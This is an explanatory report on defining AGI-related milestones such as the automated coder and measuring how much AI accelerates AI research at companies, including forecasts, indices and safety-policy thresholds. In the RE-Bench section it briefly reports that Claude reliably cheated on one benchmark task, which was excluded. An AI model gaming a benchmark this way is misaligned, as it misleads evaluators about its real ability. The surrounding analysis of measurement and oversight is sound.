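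TED-AI's more practical working definition is a system that, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, but it has to be able to do any tenth of them with half the country's AI computing power. One reader of the project's blog complained that "virtually all" made the milestone useless, since 99% can be much harder than 98%. The 95% figure answers that complaint, but taking over a job usually means doing it only as well as the person who holds it now. An AI that equalled the average accountant, translator and programmer could therefore meet the working definition while falling well short of the top experts in the headline definition.

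The project addressed a similar problem in advance when defining superintelligence. It takes the median professional to be the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. Otherwise the bar would depend on each profession's size and competence.

### Would the company rather lose its engineers?

The AI Futures Project now uses a lower bar for coding, the automated coder. Under the working definition, a company has one when AI agents using 5% of its compute are as productive by themselves as its human coders would be without AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also describes the threshold as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

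In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that a superhuman coder has to match the company's human coders after each of them has been copied 30 times and sped up 30 times, whereas an automated coder has to match them only as they are. He mentioned "various reasons" for the change without listing them. The milestone no longer requires AI to become extremely cheap and fast, which isn't necessary for replacing the coding staff either. Lifland had estimated in 2025 that reaching that stage would take about seven months of progress.

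A reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that no company has to choose between dismissing every engineer and giving up AI. Either would ruin a company in a close race, so nobody could settle a dispute by looking at what companies do. The reader added that "rather" covers a wide range, from a company that would barely survive without its engineers to one that has already let them go because they weren't worth their salaries. Someone replying for the project accepted these weaknesses, asked for a better idea and said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

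Planned Obsolescence, a blog edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, divides this range using three thresholds. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make any progress without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the field up. The automated coder milestone corresponds to parity in coding.

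AI can reach parity with a company's engineers long before the company could do without them. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with engineers and AI together, 20 with engineers alone and 21 with AI alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an automated coder, but losing them would still cut its output by 79%. Planned Obsolescence sets a stricter standard for the full automation of AI research, under which firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. To meet that standard in the example, AI alone would have to produce more than 75 units.

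AI could also greatly speed up development without meeting the milestone. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked what would happen if AI made development 10 or 100 times faster but lacked one essential skill. Engineers and AI together might then produce 100 units, engineers alone 10, and AI alone none. The company would have to keep its engineers and the milestone would go unmet, even though AI had raised output tenfold. Farming has long been in this position, since harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines but would fall by 100% without people.

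The word "all" causes trouble too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes that automation approaches 100% and never gets there. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, research runs 1 / (1 − f) times as fast:

- 80% automation makes it 5 times as fast.
- 95% makes it 20 times as fast.
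- 99% makes it 100 times as fast.

In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the curve for coding would level off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at some point. Of the two models, only this one therefore gives a date for "AI does all the coding", although their forecasts could be nearly the same up to 99%.

### Comparing AI spending with pay

Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested tracking when a company's AI spending reaches some fraction of its payroll. The reader argued that a company that spends nearly as much on AI as on its software engineers values the two about equally. Layoffs are a poor measure because labour laws affect them. A reply on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mentioned a similar economy-wide measure, which compares revenue from AI coding with the combined income of all software engineers.

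Spending appears in a company's accounts, unlike a hypothetical choice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking a related figure, capital's share of spending on AI research. But spending depends on price as well as usefulness. A company with 1,000 engineers who each cost $500,000 a year has a payroll of $500 million. If AI could do all their work for $25 million, the company would spend only 5% of payroll on it and miss the milestone. If instead the company had ten agents attempt every task and discarded nine of the results, it could reach the threshold with a much weaker system.

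The comparison would work better if it held the amount of work fixed. An auditor could estimate what the company would have to pay people to write the code it accepts from AI. This estimate still wouldn't show whether the AI could produce the code without engineers to specify and check it, which is what the automated coder milestone is supposed to mark.

### One year or 125 years

Nobody can observe the automated coder directly, so the forecasters have to use a proxy they can extrapolate. In the version of the model they used in April 2026, the proxy was the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required horizon was 1 year, and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland and Jurkovic counted a work-year as 2,000 hours, which makes these 2,000 and 250,000 hours of skilled human work.

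Lifland worked out in the blog's comments how much each of their disagreements matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's settings | Predicted arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | June 2028 |
| Time horizon now doubles every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| Required horizon also becomes 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |

Lifland's own settings give November 2029. The difference in required horizon therefore accounts for 14 of the 18 months between the first and last rows. The two of them disagree about what the milestone requires, so they would expect it on different dates even if they knew exactly how fast AI was improving.

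The effect would be even larger if progress were steady. Going from 1 year to 125 takes about seven doublings, which at 4.5 months each would be 31 months. It takes only 14 months in the model, where later doublings come faster. Lifland defends this assumption by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, so the trend has to bend upwards before that point.

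The disagreement is partly about reliability, since Kokotajlo thinks a lower success rate is enough, and partly about how to count time. A project that keeps 125 engineers busy for a year takes one calendar year but 125 years of labour, and a definition based only on "the length of the task" doesn't specify which to use. Kokotajlo also thinks AI might only need to handle tasks up to a certain length, after which it would improve faster than the remaining tasks get harder. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

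The required horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. In 2025 Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 6 months on real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives. His corresponding estimate on an extrapolation of METR's test tasks was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Forecasters have to guess where on a particular scale real work becomes possible, so a horizon of 125 years need not mean that anyone expects AI to carry out a project that long.

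These guesses can change when a new model appears. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from 3 years to 1 in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The same model was also added to the time-horizon trend used in the forecast, so it brought his date forward in two ways. A forecaster who lowers the requirement whenever progress looks impressive will tend to find that the milestone is close, though Kokotajlo may well have learned something about how much ability coding requires.

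METR can't settle the question with its current tasks. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, the latest 50% horizon was about 14 hours and the test suite was close to its limit. A one-year requirement is more than 100 times as long, even before raising the success rate to 80%. Kokotajlo had already written that he would rather extrapolate uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update that uses uplift and revenue. Uplift is also hard to measure, because developers no longer want to work without AI for a comparison. Their reluctance doesn't mean that AI has reached parity, since a developer who refuses to give up AI may still need human colleagues.

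### From RE-Bench to production work

The 2025 forecast also used a second method to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, starting from RE-Bench, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks such as making a piece of low-level code run faster or training the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Scores measure improvement on a starting point, so there is no single correct answer. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

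Lifland and Jurkovic chose 1.5 as the score at which AI saturates the benchmark. They estimated that this score would beat about 95% of human attempts and roughly equal the best person's average. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when a harness kept the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks, one because repeated attempts could succeed by luck and the other because Claude reliably cheated on it.

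They expected a system that scored 1.5 to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, so they didn't treat that score as proof of a superhuman coder. They also listed what such a system would still have to learn. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made separate estimates, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Remaining gap | Lifland's median | FutureSearch's median |
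|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month, at 80% reliability | 18 | 12.7 |
| Changes of over 20,000 lines in codebases of over 500,000 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 2 |
| The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Required cost, speed and number of agents | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 14.7 |

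FutureSearch expected AI to master long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but everything else later. Excluding the first row, its medians add up to 62 months and Lifland's to about 25. Adding medians gives only a rough total, and help from AI would shorten both totals, but the gap shows that the two disagreed mainly about how messy real work is.

In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 – Not So Fast*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch didn't trust extrapolations from small code changes to large changes in enormous codebases, because he considered them different kinds of task. His biggest disagreement was about feedback. Developers train AI on software by rewarding it when tests pass or human raters approve. If a project takes a person six months, producing examples or checking results may take about as long, which would slow down training. He also thought that teams of agents would struggle to divide up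 the work, choose an approach and combine the results, even after a human had set the overall direction.

Later evidence supports the distinction between long tasks and messy ones. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, tentatively estimated that the 50% time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks was between a month and several years as of March 2026. One of its examples was a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A definition that required only 50% reliability on month-long software projects might already have been met without any test of messier work.

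### Research taste

An AI that closed every gap in the table would still need research taste to be a superhuman AI researcher. Research taste is the project's term for skill in setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Lifland told AXRP that even unlimited coding labour might speed up AI software progress only about 15-fold in the project's model, because a company has limited compute for experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of the same compute.

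Coding is easier to test than research because programs either pass their test cases or don't. Judging whether research makes a substantial contribution is much harder, and other researchers can take a long time to agree. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this may also make research taste harder to train. But they point out that some coding has no clear right answer either, such as writing clean, secure code that does what a scientist intended. If developers find a way to train that, the same method may work for research. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one.

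They also suggested exercises that could serve as tests. In one, the AI predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. The prediction can be checked against the result, but choosing experiments takes more than prediction, since an experiment with an obvious result is easy to predict and hardly worth running. In another, the AI has no data from the past six months and must predict the most promising breakthroughs of that period. The answer key contains only ideas that people pursued, so an AI that proposed a better one might get no credit.

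A more direct test would give the AI and a group of top researchers the same compute and compare what they discover. But most experiments fail, so luck strongly affects the result. Suppose 10% of the AI's experiments lead to an improvement, compared with 5% of the researchers'. Each side would have to run about 430 experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company could afford this for small experiments, but not for large training runs, where a bad choice is most expensive.

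Forecasters have had to rely on judgement instead. Kokotajlo acknowledged in December 2025 that the project was guessing how good AI would be at choosing experiments when it reached a given time horizon. Kokotajlo expects this skill, known as taste, to improve faster than Lifland expects. Using Lifland's rate in Kokotajlo's version of the April 2026 model lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

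Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that *AI 2027* has too little detail about the specific activities that make up AI research. Without a list of these activities, an examiner can't check whether an AI does the whole job. The list would have to include parts of the work that people don't recognize as skills until an AI fails at them.

### Greenblatt's levels of research labour

Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* avoids some of these difficulties by leaving open which tasks the AI does. It ranks AI systems by how much they multiply the labour going into AI research, with levels such as 3 times and 10 times. The top level, AI that strictly dominates top human experts, is the source of the project's TED-AI. Greenblatt later wrote that he should have included the full automation of AI research as a separate level. He thinks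 it would probably come before TED-AI, which can't have any weaknesses relative to people, such as poor vision.

The scale measures labour because Greenblatt wanted a level to describe the AI itself. The effect on progress also depends on how much compute the company has for experiments and how much progress comes from better hardware, which he treats as outside factors. For AI at the 3-times level, he estimates the overall speed-up as

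2/5 × (1 + 2 × (1 − b)) + 3/5

Software accounts for two fifths of AI progress in this estimate, and the other three fifths continue at their old pace. The extra labour would triple software progress if compute weren't a constraint, and b is the share of that gain lost to the shortage of compute. At his preferred b of 25%, AI progress runs 1.6 times as fast. It runs 1.8 times as fast with no loss and 1.4 times with a loss of half. He considers the square root of the labour multiplier another reasonable starting guess for how much software progress speeds up, which would make AI progress only 1.3 times as fast.

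The choice between a constant loss and a square root matters more at the 10-times level. A constant 25% loss gives an overall speed-up of 3.7, while the square root gives 1.9. Greenblatt expects the loss to grow as research gets faster, which makes the higher figure doubtful.

The multipliers in *AI 2027* measure something different from Greenblatt's. Its figure of 5 for the superhuman coder is the speedup in software progress after accounting for compute bottlenecks, while Greenblatt's 3 and 10 apply to labour before accounting for them. If software contributes two-fifths of AI progress, the share Greenblatt uses, then making software progress five times faster would make AI progress as a whole 2.6 times faster.

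## How can anyone tell how much of a company's AI research is done by AI?

Companies and outside evaluators have used four kinds of measure to answer this question. For Anthropic alone, the multipliers range from just under 2 to 52, and the percentages from 26% to over 80%. These figures can all be correct because each is a measure of something different.

| Measure | Figure for Anthropic in 2026 | What it counts | What it misses |
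|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% of merged code | Code that the company accepts | Time spent on review, planning and deciding what to build |
| Speed-up on a set task | 52-fold | How much faster AI makes one program run | All other work |
| Share of research that AI "leads" | 26% | Tasks that AI mostly completes from a high-level prompt | How much time AI saves, and how much the tasks matter |
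| AI-attributable acceleration | Roughly 1.7 times | How much faster progress runs because of AI | Which parts of the work AI does |

The last figure is the closest to what matters for forecasts and safety policies, and also the hardest to measure. The others are easier to collect, but estimating overall progress from them takes some arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then runs

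1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does 30% of the work instantly and for free, s/k is zero. The formula then reduces to the one in METR's forecasting model, and the speed-up is 1/0.7, or only 1.43 times.

| Share of work affected | AI doubles its speed | AI makes it 10 times as fast | AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
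| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Doubling the speed of 90% of the work saves as much time as making half of the work ten times as fast. So a company where AI helps a little with nearly everything could be moving as quickly as one where AI has taken over whole areas.

The shares have to be shares of working time before AI arrived, but companies mostly record what people do now. A task that AI has made ten times faster takes up much less of the week, so a current timesheet understates its share. Counting tasks instead of hours can overstate AI's share, because people give agents many small jobs that they would never have bothered to do themselves.

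The formula also holds the mix of work fixed. When code becomes easier to produce, researchers can run more experiments and spend less time choosing among them, which would make the true gain larger than the formula's estimate. Time spent checking the AI's work reduces the gain.

### Code and set tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The Decoder put the share at over 90% in its headline about the announcement. Merged code is only one possible denominator, and a definition based on code share would have to specify the denominator in advance.

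If an engineer used to spend 30% of the week writing code and AI now writes 80% of that code, AI has taken over 24% of the engineer's work. The engineer is then 1.32 times as fast, assuming the AI's code takes none of their time. If reviewing that code takes a quarter as long as writing it did, the engineer is only 1.22 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more.

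AI's share of the code also rises when AI writes more lines than a job needs. If AI uses 400 lines for a job that a person would finish in 100, and people write 100 lines for another job of the same size, AI has done half the work but written 80% of the code. Anthropic seems aware of the general problem, since The Decoder reports that the company thinks an eightfold rise in its code output overstates the gain.

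The 52-fold figure comes from a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

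This is a large improvement on one task, with a human result for comparison and a speedup that can be checked by timing the program. But the figure of 52 measures how much faster the program runs, not how much faster the researcher works. The comparison also doesn't rule out that a person could get beyond 4 times with more than a day to try. And if work of this kind made up 10% of AI research, doing it 52 times as fast would make the whole only 1.11 times as fast, compared with 1.08 times if it were done 4 times as fast.

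### Anthropic's index of research automation

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype that tries to cover all of the company's AI research rather than one activity. It rates tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

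- **AL3, "collaborates".** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads".** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous.** AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that this produced about 15,000 model-development tasks. Anthropic grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

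By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The headline figure leaves out most of what could be speeding Anthropic up. If AL4 work ran ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would run only about 1.3 times as fast. But roughly 64% of the work is at AL3. If that work ran twice as fast as well, the overall speedup would be 2.2 times, compared with 1.5 times if it ran only 1.2 times as fast. These speeds are illustrative, and the calculation treats the index's percentages as shares of working time. Anyone estimating acceleration from the index therefore needs to know how much time AI saves on the tasks it doesn't lead.

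A rise from under 1% to 26% also needn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. If many tasks were just below the line between close direction and a high-level prompt in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all over it at once. Extrapolation is risky for the same reason. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. The trend may slow because the tasks still below AL4 are presumably the hardest for AI, but newer models will be attempting them and may keep it going.

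Claude is also grading Claude's work, and its errors could inflate the index. If the true share of AI-led work in August was 10%, and the rater wrongly classified 18% of the rest as AI-led, the index would show 26%. A constant error rate can't explain the rise, though, because it would have put the index at 18% or more in February. The trend is therefore better supported than the level, provided that Anthropic used the same rater and the same instructions for both months.

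A simple check would be to take a random sample of the tasks and have the people who did them, and some outsiders, rate them without seeing Claude's answers. The diagnosis study similarly compared an AI judge with physicians. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key metrics, and they may be able to run this check.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

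OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person "a few days".

As an operational definition this has large gaps. It names no set of tasks, no success rate and no limit on how much direction people may give. The judge was OpenAI itself, which based the claim on "our measurements". The company published several of these:

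- **Running time.** By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.
- **Spending.** The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, researchers used more than $7,000.
- **Experiments.** The number per active experimenter reached a record in August.
- **Requests for help.** Researchers posted less in a main internal channel for technical support, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

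OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher is about 25 hours of running time, roughly what one agent produces by running around the clock. The figure can be misread as three extra colleagues for every researcher. It measures input, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to it as one that finds a better training method. Anthropic's count of roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August also measures input.

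More experiments could mean faster research, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025. The drop in help-channel questions suggests that agents have replaced some human work, because nobody was trying to reduce that number and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. However, troubleshooting is a small part of research.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research tasks. Epoch AI modelled the taxonomy on O*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. Output length is a poor measure of planning, since a one-sentence decision to abandon a project may save a month of work. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge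 which results to pursue, so the small share is probably not just an artefact of measuring length.

The success figures are the most relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

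This doesn't contradict the claim, because the definition allows human direction and interns need help too. But it does show how much help can count as "direction". The figure also covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, and people stepped in on 55% of the successes, the agents would have completed only about 32% of all tasks without help. Four to eight hours is also well short of "a few days", and OpenAI found that more complex tasks need more steering.

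### What happens when the question is open

OpenAI's definition covers only "well-defined" tasks, but there is some independent evidence on how AI agents handle open-ended research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' work.

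The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. Measured by code share, AI did 100% of the work in both cases, so using code share as a test of automated research would produce a clear false pass.

Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Authors may also judge an agent's work harshly when its approach differs from their own. But the result fits OpenAI's account of what people still do in its research, and HotHardware's report that Claude executes well-specified experiments very quickly but has large gaps in judgement about which goals to choose.

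### Felt speed and measured speed

Another way to measure acceleration is to ask researchers how much faster AI makes them, and their estimates are high and rising. The Decoder describes a survey of 130 Anthropic employees in which the median estimate was 4 times with Mythos Preview. By autumn 2026, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

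Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be unreliable. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

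The trial tested early-2025 tools on large codebases that the developers knew well, so it isn't a good estimate of how AI affects the speed of Anthropic's researchers now. Its finding about perception is more relevant today. Developers who had just done the work, with and without AI, were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a later attempt to repeat the experiment. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. So the best method for checking people's impressions became less reliable as AI became more useful.

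Better survey questions may help a little. In a survey about AI tools as of around March 2026, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more valuable their output was. The two can differ widely. A researcher who makes a chart in two minutes instead of an hour has worked 30 times as fast, but the chart adds little value if it wasn't worth an hour of anyone's time.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI helped as much as having every employee work about 1.55 times as fast, rather than 4 times. This measure is called "serial labour acceleration". For research engineering alone, the estimate is 1.75. Redwood Research has low confidence in these numbers, but believes that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would put the overall figure closer to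 1.5 than to 4.

Employees can accurately report how much AI speeds up their own tasks, but that figure can mislead anyone who applies it to the whole company. Under the partial-automation formula, a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, doubles the overall speed. A 6-fold gain on the same share still makes the overall speed 1.85 times as high. Even accurate reports of very large gains are therefore of little use for estimating overall progress unless employees also report how much of the work the gains apply to.

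### Measuring the acceleration itself

An evaluator can measure how fast a company's models improve and then ask how much of any change is due to AI, instead of adding up contributions. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, around 15 interviews and extensive internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

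The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only statistical error. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

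The estimate also depends on which models are included. Thezvi notes that an earlier estimate from Anthropic's own documents was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Outsiders who can test only released models would therefore have seen less acceleration.

The next step is to estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% by Bot Mutiny's account. At 80%, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as it used to be. Dividing the overall speedup of 2 by 1.2 gives an AI speedup of about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the overall speedup, and 2.1 with its high figure of 3. These results are rough because the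 80% is a guess.

Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously. That is consistent with the index of research automation, where most of the work is at AL3.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's assessment, which is about 100 pages long, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is partly convincing, since a full account of why research is speeding up would help others do the same.

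It is still much more than the public has for any other company. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. METR's result also covers only "well-specified tasks", which benchmarks can score. A controlled experiment would give better evidence about people, and The Decoder reports that METR would find one extremely informative. However, the same researchers would have to work both with and without AI.

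### Thresholds in safety policies

In their safety policies, AI companies use some of these measures as triggers for stronger precautions. The three leading companies have chosen quite different triggers, and all three have changed the wording of theirs.

| Company and policy | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | October 2024: AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, or dramatically accelerate progress | March 2025: the two become separate levels. "Dramatic" means two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
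| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023: the top level includes AI that conducts AI research fully autonomously, such as finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency | April 2025: the top level is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024: AI could significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | September 2025: AI has been used to accelerate development, and progress is substantially faster than historical rates |

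OpenAI's 2025 version also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Google DeepMind has a separate level for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost as the team.

A sustained doubling of the pace of progress would probably cross Anthropic's threshold and arguably Google DeepMind's "substantially", but it would be far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Because Google DeepMind dropped its numerical threshold, two careful people could now look at the same data and disagree about whether the company has crossed the line. Google DeepMind also replaced "could" with "has been used", so a model that would triple the pace of research now crosses the line only after the company has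 used it that way. This makes a false fail more likely.

Anthropic's 2025 wording compares progress with 2018–2024, but METR's twofold estimate compares it with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in the later period, a twofold speedup over METR's baseline is more than twofold over Anthropic's.

### Asking the staff

As its benchmarks approached saturation, Anthropic relied increasingly on asking employees whether a model had reached its threshold of an entry-level researcher, though the threshold seems testable by giving the model a junior researcher's work. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three thought this likely, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with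 this. It reported that all five either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

The follow-up may well have corrected misunderstandings, but it could only lower the count because it went only to people who had answered yes. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question, or changed their minds if a colleague had asked them to reconsider. A fairer procedure would have had someone outside the company follow up with everyone, or with an equal share of each group.

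METR also criticised the survey evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR had seen more than the public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

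Reports of productivity gains raise the opposite problem, because they point towards danger and people discount them. On the page of wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, people discussed an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of a model reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3. One participant didn't believe it, citing METR's trial. That may be right, but a company that treats employees' opinions as good evidence when they say the model is weak can't dismiss them as noise when they say it is strong.

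### When the estimate is 1.97

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much can depend on a numerical threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

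If such an estimate has an error with a standard deviation of only 10%, and is equally likely to be too high or too low, there is about a 44% chance that the true value is above 2 and that "Not yet by a factor of 2" is false. To reduce the risk of missing this, a policy could instead apply its precautions once the company can no longer show that the figure is below 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish replied to METR that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but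 "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

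## How are many separate skills turned into one verdict of general intelligence?

The thresholds in these safety policies concern one kind of work, AI research, but AGI covers many. An AI system can be far better than people at some kinds of work and nearly useless at others, and researchers call such a system "jagged". Deciding whether a system is AGI requires a rule for combining its results on different kinds of work, and the same system can pass under one rule and fail under another.

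### Four rules and one invented system

Suppose an examiner tests a system on five skills, each scored out of 100 with a pass mark of 70. The system scores 98 for general knowledge, 95 for writing, 100 for mathematics, 72 for planning and 5 for remembering new information.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 70 | 74 | Pass |
| Minimum of at least 70 | 5 | Fail |
| Pass every test | One test failed | Fail |
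| Pass more than half of the tests | 80% passed | Pass |

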